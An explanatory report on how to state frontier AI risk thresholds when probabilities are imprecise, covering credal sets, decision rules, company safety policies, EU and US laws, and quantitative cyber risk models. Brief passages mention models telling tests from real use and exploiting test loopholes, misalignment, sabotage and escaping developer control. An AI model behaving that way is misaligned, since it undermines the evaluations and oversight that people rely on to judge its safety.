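# How to state frontier AI risk thresholds when the probabilities are imprecise

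## Risk thresholds and imprecise probabilities

A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm from an activity. If the risk is above the limit, the people in charge must make the activity safer or stop it. Regulators have long set such limits for reactors and aircraft. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies agreed to set thresholds of some kind for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones. Applying a threshold to risk itself requires estimating the probability of harm, and for many harms from AI, informed estimates differ by a factor of ten or more.

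Risk here means the combination of a harm's probability and severity. A 1% chance of an epidemic is a much greater risk than a 1% chance of a day-long power cut because an epidemic is more severe. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that safety standards define risk this way. General business standards use the word more broadly, for any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's aims, including gains.

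A usable threshold must also specify which harms count and over what period. US rules for rocket launches once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three main hazards, and later a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The total permitted risk stayed about the same even though the stated limit more than tripled, because the three earlier limits added up to 90 in a million.

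### Three kinds of threshold

The launch example comes from *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), which sorts AI thresholds by what they measure. A compute threshold is set on the amount of computation used to train a model. Developers can measure this easily and forecast it before training begins, but it is a poor guide to harm, so Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung would use it only as a filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

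A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which the developer must add safeguards or halt, such as the ability to give workable instructions for obtaining a biological weapon. Developers test for these abilities with model evaluations. Ability is a better guide to harm than compute, but it is still indirect, because the danger a capable model adds also depends on how many malicious people can use it, how skilled they are, and how well society has prepared. The risk from the same ability can therefore change over time.

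Only a risk threshold refers to the harm itself. That makes it the best basis for a decision in principle, but also the hardest to apply, because someone has to estimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds indirectly. A company or regulator first sets a risk threshold, then builds a risk model, which is a chain of steps from an AI model's abilities to harm, with a probability or quantity for each step. It uses the risk model to find the level of ability at which risk would exceed the threshold. That level becomes the capability threshold, which guides most day-to-day decisions. Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them, at least until the estimates improve.

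This is sensible advice, but it only moves the imprecise probabilities to an earlier stage. Somebody still has to judge at what level of capability the risk becomes too high, and a tenfold error in that judgement puts the capability threshold in the wrong place. Developers who skip the risk model have the same problem. Ziosi and colleagues observe that company thresholds mostly capture the possibility of harm and often neglect the external conditions that determine how large the risk is. A developer who sets a capability threshold on that basis still makes a judgement about probability, but leaves it unstated.

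### The limit and the estimate

Applying a risk threshold means comparing an estimate of the risk with a limit. The limit can be exact because someone chooses it. For example, someone might decide that society should bear at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of some catastrophe. The US aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour is also exact. The risk estimate is a claim about the world, so it can't be more precise than the evidence behind it.

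In standard practice, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, then analyses the risk and compares the result with those criteria. Better evidence improves only the risk estimate. How much risk to accept is a value judgement, as experts acknowledged at a 2025 meeting in Paris described in the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They added that expressing a limit as a number can hide how much it depends on such a judgement.

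An imprecise estimate is a problem only when its range crosses the limit. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year. If careful analysts put the probability between 1 in a million and 1 in 50,000, they are unsure by a factor of twenty, but the decision is easy because every value in the range is below the limit. If they put it between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, some values meet the limit and others exceed it by up to a factor of ten, so the analysts cannot tell whether the risk is within the limit.

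Making the limit vague as well, for instance by permitting release if the risk is "low", makes the problem worse. The analysts are still uncertain what the risk is, and they no longer have a definite limit to compare it with.

### Why estimates of AI risk are imprecise

Frontier AI has a short record of incidents, so estimates of its risks rest mostly on modelling and expert judgement, which Koessler and colleagues consider less reliable. Participants at the OECD meeting raised the same difficulty and were told that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. That example shows that a young industry can begin work on limits, but not that its early risk estimates were reliable.

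Models also change after assessment. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that gains in ability come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. An estimate made at release may therefore describe a weaker system than the one people use a few months later. The report also warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so pre-release tests could miss a dangerous ability.

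Attackers also adapt. In an exercise at RAND, an American research institute, teams of researchers played hostile groups planning a biological attack, and access to a language model made little appreciable difference to their plans. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) asks whether the same teams would later have converged on a deadlier weapon or found other ways to do harm with such models. The exercise could not show this, and it covered only the models available at the time. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

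Probabilities are also imprecise because informed people disagree about them. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports the answers of 1,321 AI researchers to a survey question about the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. If the limit were 10%, which would be far too lax, the median would fall within it and the mean would exceed it. Some of the spread may come from the question, which set no date and named no system. But superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, also differ from subject experts on such risks by roughly a factor of ten.

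Agreement would not prove much either, because a narrow spread of answers can come from a shared source. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, and the middle 90% of their answers fell in a far narrower range, between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk's explanation is that the models probably repeat their training data, including published polls of experts.

The hardest gap to close concerns harms that no one has thought of. Carpenter and colleagues point out that with a new drug, doctors already know what liver damage looks like and how serious it is, but not its probability at a given dose. With frontier AI, the list of possible harms is itself incomplete. Suppose a risk model covers three separate routes to a catastrophe, with yearly probabilities of 3, 2 and 1 in 100,000. The total is 6 in 100,000, which is below a limit of 1 in 10,000. But even if all three numbers are right, that total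 is only a lower bound, because the model may omit other routes. If those add more than 4 in 100,000, the true figure exceeds the limit, and the model can't show whether they do.

All of these are gaps in knowledge, which risk analysts distinguish from chance. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual distinction. Chance variation (aleatory uncertainty) is the randomness that remains however much one learns, as in the toss of a fair coin. Lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) shrinks as evidence comes in. In the paper's example, an evaluator says the chance that a model gives inaccurate information is between 25% and 50%, rather than exactly 40%. The lower bound is the chance of getting two heads in two tosses of a fair coin, and the upper bound is the chance of getting heads in a single toss.

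A limit of 1 in 10,000 allows a small probability of harm, but it does not account for uncertainty about what that probability is. Whoever writes the threshold has to address that uncertainty separately.

### An urn with sixty unknown marbles

A standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) is enough to define the terms. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one marble at random.

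A point probability is a single number for how likely an event is. The point probability of drawing red is 30/90, or 1/3. Drawing blue has no point probability, because the urn may hold anywhere from zero to sixty blue marbles. It has a probability interval, which is a lower and an upper bound on the probability of one event. The interval for blue runs from 0 to 2/3, and yellow has the same interval.

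A credal set is the set of all probability distributions that the evidence leaves open. For the urn, each distribution gives red a probability of 1/3, blue some probability *b* from 0 to 2/3, and yellow the remaining 2/3 − *b*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests picturing a committee in which each member holds one of these distributions. Strictly, the sixty blue and yellow marbles allow only 61 values of *b*. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), which applies credal sets to AI regulation, includes every value from 0 to 2/3 because it requires the set to be closed and convex, meaning that the set contains its boundary and every weighted average of its members.

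The lower and upper probabilities of an event are the smallest and largest values that any distribution in the credal set gives it. The upper probability that an event happens equals one minus the lower probability that it does not. If a developer showed that "no catastrophe this year" has a probability of at least 0.9999 under every distribution in the set, it would also have shown that the upper probability of catastrophe is at most 1 in 10,000.

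Harms come in different sizes, so a threshold may concern an expected loss, which is each possible loss multiplied by its probability and then added up. Let a blue marble cost £90, a yellow one £60 and a red one nothing. The expected loss in pounds is

90*b* + 60(2/3 − *b*) = 40 + 30*b*.

It is smallest when *b* is 0 and largest when *b* is 2/3. The lower expectation is therefore £40 and the upper expectation £60.

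A credal set and a list of separate intervals also give different results here. An analyst who has only the intervals for blue and yellow, and takes the worse end of each, gets 90 × 2/3 + 60 × 2/3 = £100. No urn of this kind has an expected loss that high, because more blue marbles mean fewer yellow ones, and the separate intervals leave out that constraint. If the limit on expected loss were £70, the credal set would show that the urn meets it, while adding the worst cases would wrongly suggest a breach.

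The urn is famous for how people bet on it. Given a choice between a prize for drawing red and the same prize for drawing blue, many choose red. Given the same choice between "not red" and "not blue", many choose "not red". Both times they take the bet with known odds, but no single probability distribution fits both choices. The first requires red to be more probable than blue. The second requires blue and yellow together to be more probable than red and yellow together, and therefore blue to be more probable than red. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, held that such behaviour is deliberate and orderly even though no one can infer probabilities from it.

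Psychologists and economists still disagree about this pattern. Some experiments find it less often than its reputation suggests, and one explanation for the pattern is that people suspect whoever offers the bet of having an advantage. For risk thresholds, the psychology matters less than the information a single number leaves out. An analyst who assumes an even split of the sixty marbles gives blue a probability of 1/3, the same as red. A reader who sees only the two probabilities cannot tell that one came from a count and the other from a guess.

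### Where the ideas come from

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described a kind of uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. Ellsberg's bets tested the idea forty years later. From the 1970s the philosopher Isaac Levi developed an account of belief that uses a set of probability functions instead of the usual single function. He insisted that a refusal to name a number may come from "a very clear and cool judgement", in words that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* quotes, that the evidence would make any exact number arbitrary, rather than from confusion. Peter Walley's book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) brought the mathematics together and popularized the term "imprecise probabilities". AI researchers still build on Levi's and Walley's work. For example,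 *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites them for its account of choice by lower expectations.

Levi also distinguished between having a definite probability in mind but not managing to express it, and having evidence that supports no definite probability. An AI expert who answers "somewhere between 1% and 10%" could be in either position. Better questioning would narrow the range in the first case, but only more evidence would narrow it in the second. Policy analysts speak of deep uncertainty when the evidence does not support a single distribution or experts cannot agree on one.

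### Two questions

Anyone who writes a risk threshold for frontier AI must therefore decide whether it applies to a single probability, an interval, or a credal set. Ziosi and colleagues list how to present risk estimates as one of the field's open problems. Single scores are easy to compare and add up, but they can compress uncertainty and look more exact than they are.

Regulators also need a decision rule, because an interval or a credal set does not pick an option by itself. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) notes that acting on a credal set requires such a rule and that researchers have proposed several. If the limit is again 1 in 10,000 a year and the estimate runs from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, regulators with the same evidence can reach different decisions depending on the rule they use. A regulator who goes by the upper end will block the release.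 One who asks only whether release is the best option under at least one distribution in the set (the test called E-admissibility) may allow it. A third might use the info-gap approach, which starts from a best estimate and asks how wrong it could be before the system exceeds the limit.

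## How AI safety frameworks and laws word their thresholds

Most of the thresholds that AI developers worked under in late 2026 describe what a model can do. The European Union's code of practice and the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind list capabilities a model must not have without extra safeguards. They then require the remaining risk to be acceptable or small, but describe that standard only in words. Laws in California and New York give numbers for deaths and damage, but no probabilities. None of these texts sets a numerical limit on the probability of a catastrophe, uses credal sets, or names a decision rule for cases where the probability estimate is a range.

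### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk", its term for harm on a large scale. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out steps a company can take to show that it complies. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance.

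Under Measure 3.4, a company must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but it may use a risk score, a risk matrix, a probability distribution or any other adequate format. The measure gives three examples: a single label, such as "moderate" or "critical"; a pair of labels, "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high"; and a pair of ranges, "X-Y%" for the probability and "X-Y EUR damage" for the severity.

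The range in the third example comes from a risk matrix, so it may or may not express uncertainty about the probability. Suppose the matrix has a band from 1% to 10%. An analyst with a single best guess of 3% would enter that band, and so would an analyst whose evidence leaves open everything from 1% to 10%. The range describes the second analyst's uncertainty, but for the first it reflects only how the company drew its matrix. A third analyst, whose evidence leaves open everything from 0.5% to 20%, has no band that fits and must pick one that understates her uncertainty.

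Measure 4.1 covers how a company decides whether a risk is acceptable. For each systemic risk, the company must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. Other measures, including risk estimates, are optional. If tiers do not suit a risk, the company may use other criteria, except for four risks the Code singles out: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

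A company can therefore estimate a probability under Measure 3.4 and then judge acceptability under Measure 4.1 using tiers that contain no probability. The company must take the risk analysis into account, but the text does not specify how a figure such as 1–10% should affect the result.

A safety margin accounts for uncertainty by leaving extra distance between the estimate and the limit. The margin must be "appropriate" and allow for three kinds of error. A model may gain abilities after the assessment. The assessment may have missed abilities the model already had, and the company should consider how accurate similar assessments have been. Safeguards may fail, for example because users find ways around them.

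That is a good list of what can go wrong, but it gives no formula for the margin, and the size of the margin can decide whether a company passes. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year and a company estimates its risk at 1 in 50,000. The company passes with a threefold margin, which requires an estimate below 1 in 30,000, but fails with a tenfold margin, which requires one below 1 in 100,000. It could call either margin appropriate. If the tier is a level of ability, the margin also has to be measured in ability, for example as a gap in test scores, and converting a tenfold uncertainty about harm into points on a test is even harder.

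Under Measure 7.2 of the Code, the company must send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the decision to proceed and gives details of the margins, so officials can ask why it chose a particular margin, such as a factor of three. The report must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

Measure 4.2 is firmer. A company may proceed only if it has found the risks acceptable. If they are unacceptable, or likely to become so soon, it must first take measures such as withholding or restricting the model, add safeguards and assess the risks again. The measure does not specify how to judge acceptability when half of an interval lies above the limit. The closest thing to a rule for that case is a recital endorsing the precautionary principle where scientific data do not yet permit a complete assessment. A cautious reader might take that to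 mean judging by the upper end of the interval, though Samwald and colleagues do not say this.

They are more explicit about forecasts. Each company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The estimate may be a time range or a probability distribution, and the company must state the assumptions and uncertainties behind it.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

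Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. It contains four capability thresholds:

- A model could "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons.
- A model could replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind.
- People rely heavily on AI systems with access to sensitive assets, and it is "plausible" that those systems could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
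- AI could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers.

Some of these thresholds include numbers, but they measure ability, cost or severity rather than probability. The weapons threshold covers new weapons that could do harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. For research, one test is whether models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is whether AI progress has doubled in speed, with automated research plausibly a major reason. The policy defines doubling as two normal years of progress in one year, so if a normal year multiplies the effective scale of AI systems by 9, a year at double speed multiplies it by about 81.

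The policy calls for "a strong argument" about safety past each threshold. For the first weapons threshold, the developer should argue that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm by using or stealing the model. "Significantly" could refer to either the relative or the absolute increase in probability. If a model raised the yearly probability of such harm from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000, the risk would double, which sounds significant, but the absolute increase would be only 1 in 100,000, which may not.

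These standards are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to meet them if other developers do not. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development. It does commit to delaying development or deployment in some cases, for instance if it cannot yet make the strong argument and has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors on the most capable models. GovAI, a research organisation in Oxford, thinks it better for a company to be honest about such constraints than to retain commitments it will not follow. But GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* raises the worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

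The research threshold applies if Anthropic comes to "observe or expect" the doubling, and the word "expect" has already made a difference. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was about a single model and the later one about the company's overall progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had earlier found it plausible that models from July had already passed the early warning threshold, although METR agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low.

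"Expect" is also ambiguous when the forecast is uncertain. Suppose a company sees a 40% chance that progress will run at four times the old speed and a 60% chance that it will stay at the old speed. The average forecast is 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2 times the old speed, which is more than double, but the speed will probably not double. Whether the company "expects" a doubling depends on whether it uses the average or the more likely outcome, which the policy does not specify.

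Anthropic's first policy called for a safety margin of six times the training computation between the models it tested and those that might reach a dangerous threshold. In October 2024 it replaced this margin with a general requirement to estimate informally how further development would affect a model's abilities. It explained that the science of evaluation could not yet support confident predictions about how large the margin should be. In its published history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) adds that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin, and that staff had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It thought the resulting risk was minimal, but noted that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. The EU's drafters now ask every signatory for a similar kind of margin.

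On 30 November 2026 Anthropic made an equally informal decision to delay its latest frontier model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei said the company could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied" with progress by January. Waiting may well have been the right decision, but outsiders cannot check a condition that depends on whether the company is satisfied.

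### "Low" and "very low"

The policy also requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report must assess the risk that remains after safeguards, for each threat and overall, and explain whether the benefits justify it. The policy doesn't require a probability, and the ratings are in words, although Anthropic described the reports as documents that "quantify risk" when it introduced them in February 2026.

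The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, describes risks with verbal estimates. It calls serious misalignment that is both unknown and widespread "very unlikely", where misalignment means, roughly, that a model's internal computations work towards something unethical or unintended. It describes the expected harm from known misalignment as "low". Catastrophic harm from one kind of misalignment is "likely to be mitigated", while for another kind mitigation is only "somewhat likely".

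Behind these words is a structure that could hold numbers. A LessWrong post, *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, lays it out. Anthropic defines the risk as the total catastrophic harm to be expected from misaligned models after safeguards. It then splits the main part of that risk into three kinds of misalignment and treats each as a product:

risk = probability that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop.

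In the post, Anthropic rates the first factor high and the other two low for known misalignment. For unknown, widespread misalignment, it rates the first very low and the third somewhat low, but gives no level for the second.

Words like "high" and "low" can't be multiplied unless they are given numbers. Suppose "high" means 50% to 100% and "low" means 1% to 10%, with harm measured as a share of a full catastrophe. Anthropic's rating of high × low × low then ranges from 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00005 to 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The top of that range is 200 times the bottom, and a reader who gave the words other meanings would get another range. A limit of 1 in 10,000 lies inside the range, so a reader can't tell whether the rating is above or below it.

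The August report contains a safety margin of sorts. Anthropic concluded from the report's claims that this main part of the risk was very low, but gave it the higher rating of "low" because of increased uncertainty. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that the uncertainty justified this, but points out that it may not have changed the overall rating. Anthropic separately rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and the overall risk can't be lower than any of its parts.

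Moving up one word, such as from "very low" to "low", is a sensible response to doubt, but the size of the margin it adds is unknown. If "low" starts at ten times the level of "very low", the margin is about tenfold. On a finer scale, it could be much smaller.

Anthropic's risk ratings in 2026 show how imprecise terms like "low" and "very low" are. In April, Anthropic rated the overall risk from its Mythos Preview model "very low, but higher than for previous models", so the label stayed the same even though the risk had risen. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its report on the next model, Mythos 5, because the summary gave the alignment risk as "low" and a later section gave it as "very low". In August, Anthropic raised its misalignment rating to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent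 cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic also restated February's rating for chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low" after discovering a gap in its safeguards. Filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

All of these changes were between the same two words. With numbers, readers could have seen whether the filter gap raised the estimate by a tenth or multiplied it by fifty.

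### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework also relies on capability thresholds. A model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it could open up new ones. In biology, for example, High capability means being able to give novices meaningful help to create known threats. The framework defines severe harm with numbers, as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it describes likelihood in words. Before releasing a model with High capability, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

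That sentence gives only the severity half of a risk threshold. A reader can tell roughly how many deaths count as severe, but not whether a sufficiently small yearly probability would be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million.

The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) comes closer to the language of probability. Its thresholds are called "critical capability levels", and a model reaches the first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". A limit on expected harm is a risk threshold in form, but the company gives no figure. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths and a 1 in 10 chance of 10,000 deaths both come to 1,000 expected deaths, and it is unclear from the wording whether either would reach the level.

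Google DeepMind also keeps a buffer by setting an alert threshold on its early tests, intended to give warning that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of testing. Like the EU's safety margin, this buffer allows for error in measuring a model's ability, but not for uncertainty about how much harm that ability would cause.

### The laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The law lets large developers choose the thresholds they use to tell whether a model's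 capabilities could pose such a risk, but requires them to describe those thresholds in a published framework.

SB 53 uses a figure of 50 people to define which disasters count, but describes the required probability only as "foreseeable and material". If one model had a 1 in 10 chance of causing an incident that kills 60 people and another had a 1 in 10 million chance, both would meet the size threshold. Most people would call the first risk material and the second immaterial, but the law gives no probability that separates them. Anthropic's policy does not adopt any particular statutory definition. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, with existential threats as an example, and Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a separate document.

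New York's legislature passed a stricter test in June 2025. That version of the RAISE Act would have barred a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after she and legislators agreed on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

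"Unreasonable risk" is the only phrase in these texts with a well-known decision rule behind it, although the act does not include that rule. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a person is negligent if they failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. This rule gives a clear answer when the probability is a single number, but it may not when the probability is an interval. Suppose a harm of $1 billion has a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, so the expected loss is between $10,000 and $1 million. A $200,000 safeguard would be required at the upper end and optional at the lower end, and a court would still have to choose which end to use.

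The table classifies the texts by their wording.

| Text | Form of the threshold | How it expresses likelihood | Size of harm given without a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Capability tiers with a safety margin | Labels, ranges or distributions, as the company chooses | None |
| Anthropic's policy | Capability | "Significantly more likely", "plausible" | Comparable to COVID-19, for new weapons |
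| Anthropic's August report | Verbal rating | "Low", "very unlikely", "somewhat likely" | None |
| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | Capability | "Sufficiently minimize" | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025) | Capability, defined by expected harm | "Additional expected harm" | "Severe scale", with no figure |
| California's SB 53 | Verbal | "Foreseeable and material risk" | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion |
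| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | Verbal | "Unreasonable risk" | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion |

### Outside scores for the company frameworks

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. Several criteria concern risk tolerance, meaning how much risk a company is willing to accept. The least demanding requires the company to state its tolerance for every risk, at least in words. A stricter one requires probabilities for described scenarios, and the strictest requires numbers for both probability and severity.

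Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%, so companies lagging behind their peers only partly explains the low scores. Nearly all the companies shared certain gaps, including the lack of a quantitative risk tolerance.

A low score on that criterion means that an outsider can't use a company's policy to tell whether the company is cautious or reckless. It does not prove that the company takes large risks, because a very cautious developer could still write its policy in words. A company could also raise its score by publishing a single number that it has no reliable way of comparing with anything.

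### Why capability thresholds still do most of the work

That last possibility is one reason Koessler and colleagues hold that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. If experts' estimates differ by a factor of ten and a rule halts any release with an estimated risk above 1 in 10,000, the choice of expert would in practice decide whether the release is halted. Capability thresholds avoid some of this problem. A company can test for an ability before release, and two teams that run the same test should get similar results. The company can also decide in advance which safeguards each ability requires, without knowing how many would-be attackers there are.

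Anthropic's experience suggests that this advantage is shrinking. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed its research threshold, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It revised the wording of that threshold in April and July, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It also revised the threshold for new weapons in May. Some revision is healthy when the first wording was poor, but thezvi expects that a developer whose model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless will change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. He would rather companies honoured what they wrote, even at some disadvantage to themselves.

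With a stated risk threshold, outsiders could ask whether a company's rewritten capability threshold still keeps the risk below the same limit. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ultimately set that limit.

The Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind policies described here follow only half of Koessler and colleagues' advice. They rely on capability thresholds to make decisions but contain no numerical risk threshold to inform those decisions. A policy that followed the advice in full would have both. Its risk threshold might limit the probability of an incident that kills more than 1,000 people to 1 in 10,000 a year. Its capability threshold would then be the level of ability at which, according to the company's risk model, that limit might be exceeded.

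## From risk models to risk intervals and capability thresholds

To derive a capability threshold from a limit on risk, a company needs a quantitative risk model. In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI published a method for building such models, along with a study that applies it to cyberattacks. The simulations give a distribution of possible damage, so the uncertainty is still visible when the result is compared with a limit. But the width of that distribution depends heavily on how the analyst thinks errors in different parts of the model are related, and a wider distribution makes the capability threshold more uncertain.

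*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) finds that most existing work on AI risk treats mapping the steps to a harm and estimating its likelihood and severity as separate tasks. It also finds that published estimates tend to overlook how the probabilities of different events depend on one another.

### SaferAI's six steps

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) begin by choosing scenarios. For cyberattacks, a scenario combines a type of attacker, target and attack. The standard lists they use give 560 combinations, so they keep a few that are plausible, likely to change with AI and, in most cases, common in the past.

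They then break each scenario into factors:

expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success.

If 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed and each success costs $200,000, the expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises all four factors by half, the damage rises to about $101 million, because 1.5⁴ is about 5. The probability of success is usually a product as well, since an attacker has to get through several steps. Splitting the attack into smaller steps makes each one easier to estimate, but the model may then miss routes that an expert judging the whole attack would have allowed for.

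The third step is to estimate what each factor would be without AI, using past incidents and crime statistics, and have an expert review the estimates. To test the review, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, and he disputed all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer.

Next they choose indicators of AI ability, mainly benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Experiments comparing people working with and without AI would be better evidence, but they are expensive and quickly go out of date.

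In the fifth step, experts link the benchmark to the factors. For example, they estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to a model is to develop this type of malware if a given task is the hardest the model can reliably solve. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. Each time, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. They discuss their answers as a group and then revise them privately.

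Finally, a computer combines the experts' answers by drawing a value for each factor from their ranges, calculating the damage, and repeating this many times. The results support statements such as "there is an X% probability of more than $Y of damage a year", which can be compared with a limit.

One scenario covers only part of a risk, so the limit has to be scaled down before it is applied to that scenario. If a whole category has a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year and the scenario makes up a tenth of the category's risk, the scenario's share of the limit is 1 in 100,000 a year. The tenth is also an estimate, and it could easily be as wrong as any other number in the model.

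### Results for cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They used two benchmarks of 40 tasks each. Cybench consists of hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The baseline is a world without useful AI. The study compares it with a world where attackers have the best models of October 2025, which solved about 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, and one where they have a hypothetical model that solves every task in both. The study assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the models, and it leaves out new defences.

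Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These nine covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. That scenario alone required 50 sets of estimates from each expert (ten factors at five levels of ability). For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead, having it answer in the roles of five invented specialists. A human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

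With the 2025 models, the estimated damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios, and most of all in phishing. It fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large firms. Some of the fall reflects the language model's reasoning that AI tools would slow down or mislead these attackers. The rest comes from how it stated its uncertainty. It often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the no-AI baseline, and this lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the study uses a distribution with

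mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

A PERT distribution with a minimum of 1, a most likely value of 2 and a maximum of 15 has a mean of 4. If the maximum drops to 3, the mean falls to 2, though the most likely value is still 2. An estimator who sets the maximum too low out of overconfidence can therefore make AI look safer.

Humans and the language model both estimated the small-firm scenario, and the humans' figures for the increase in total risk were in places more than ten times higher. The language model's probabilities for the attack steps were within 6% of the humans' on average. The gap came from the quantities (attackers, attempts and damage), which the language model estimated up to 70% lower. If all three were 70% lower, the total would be about 37 times lower, because 0.3³ is 0.027.

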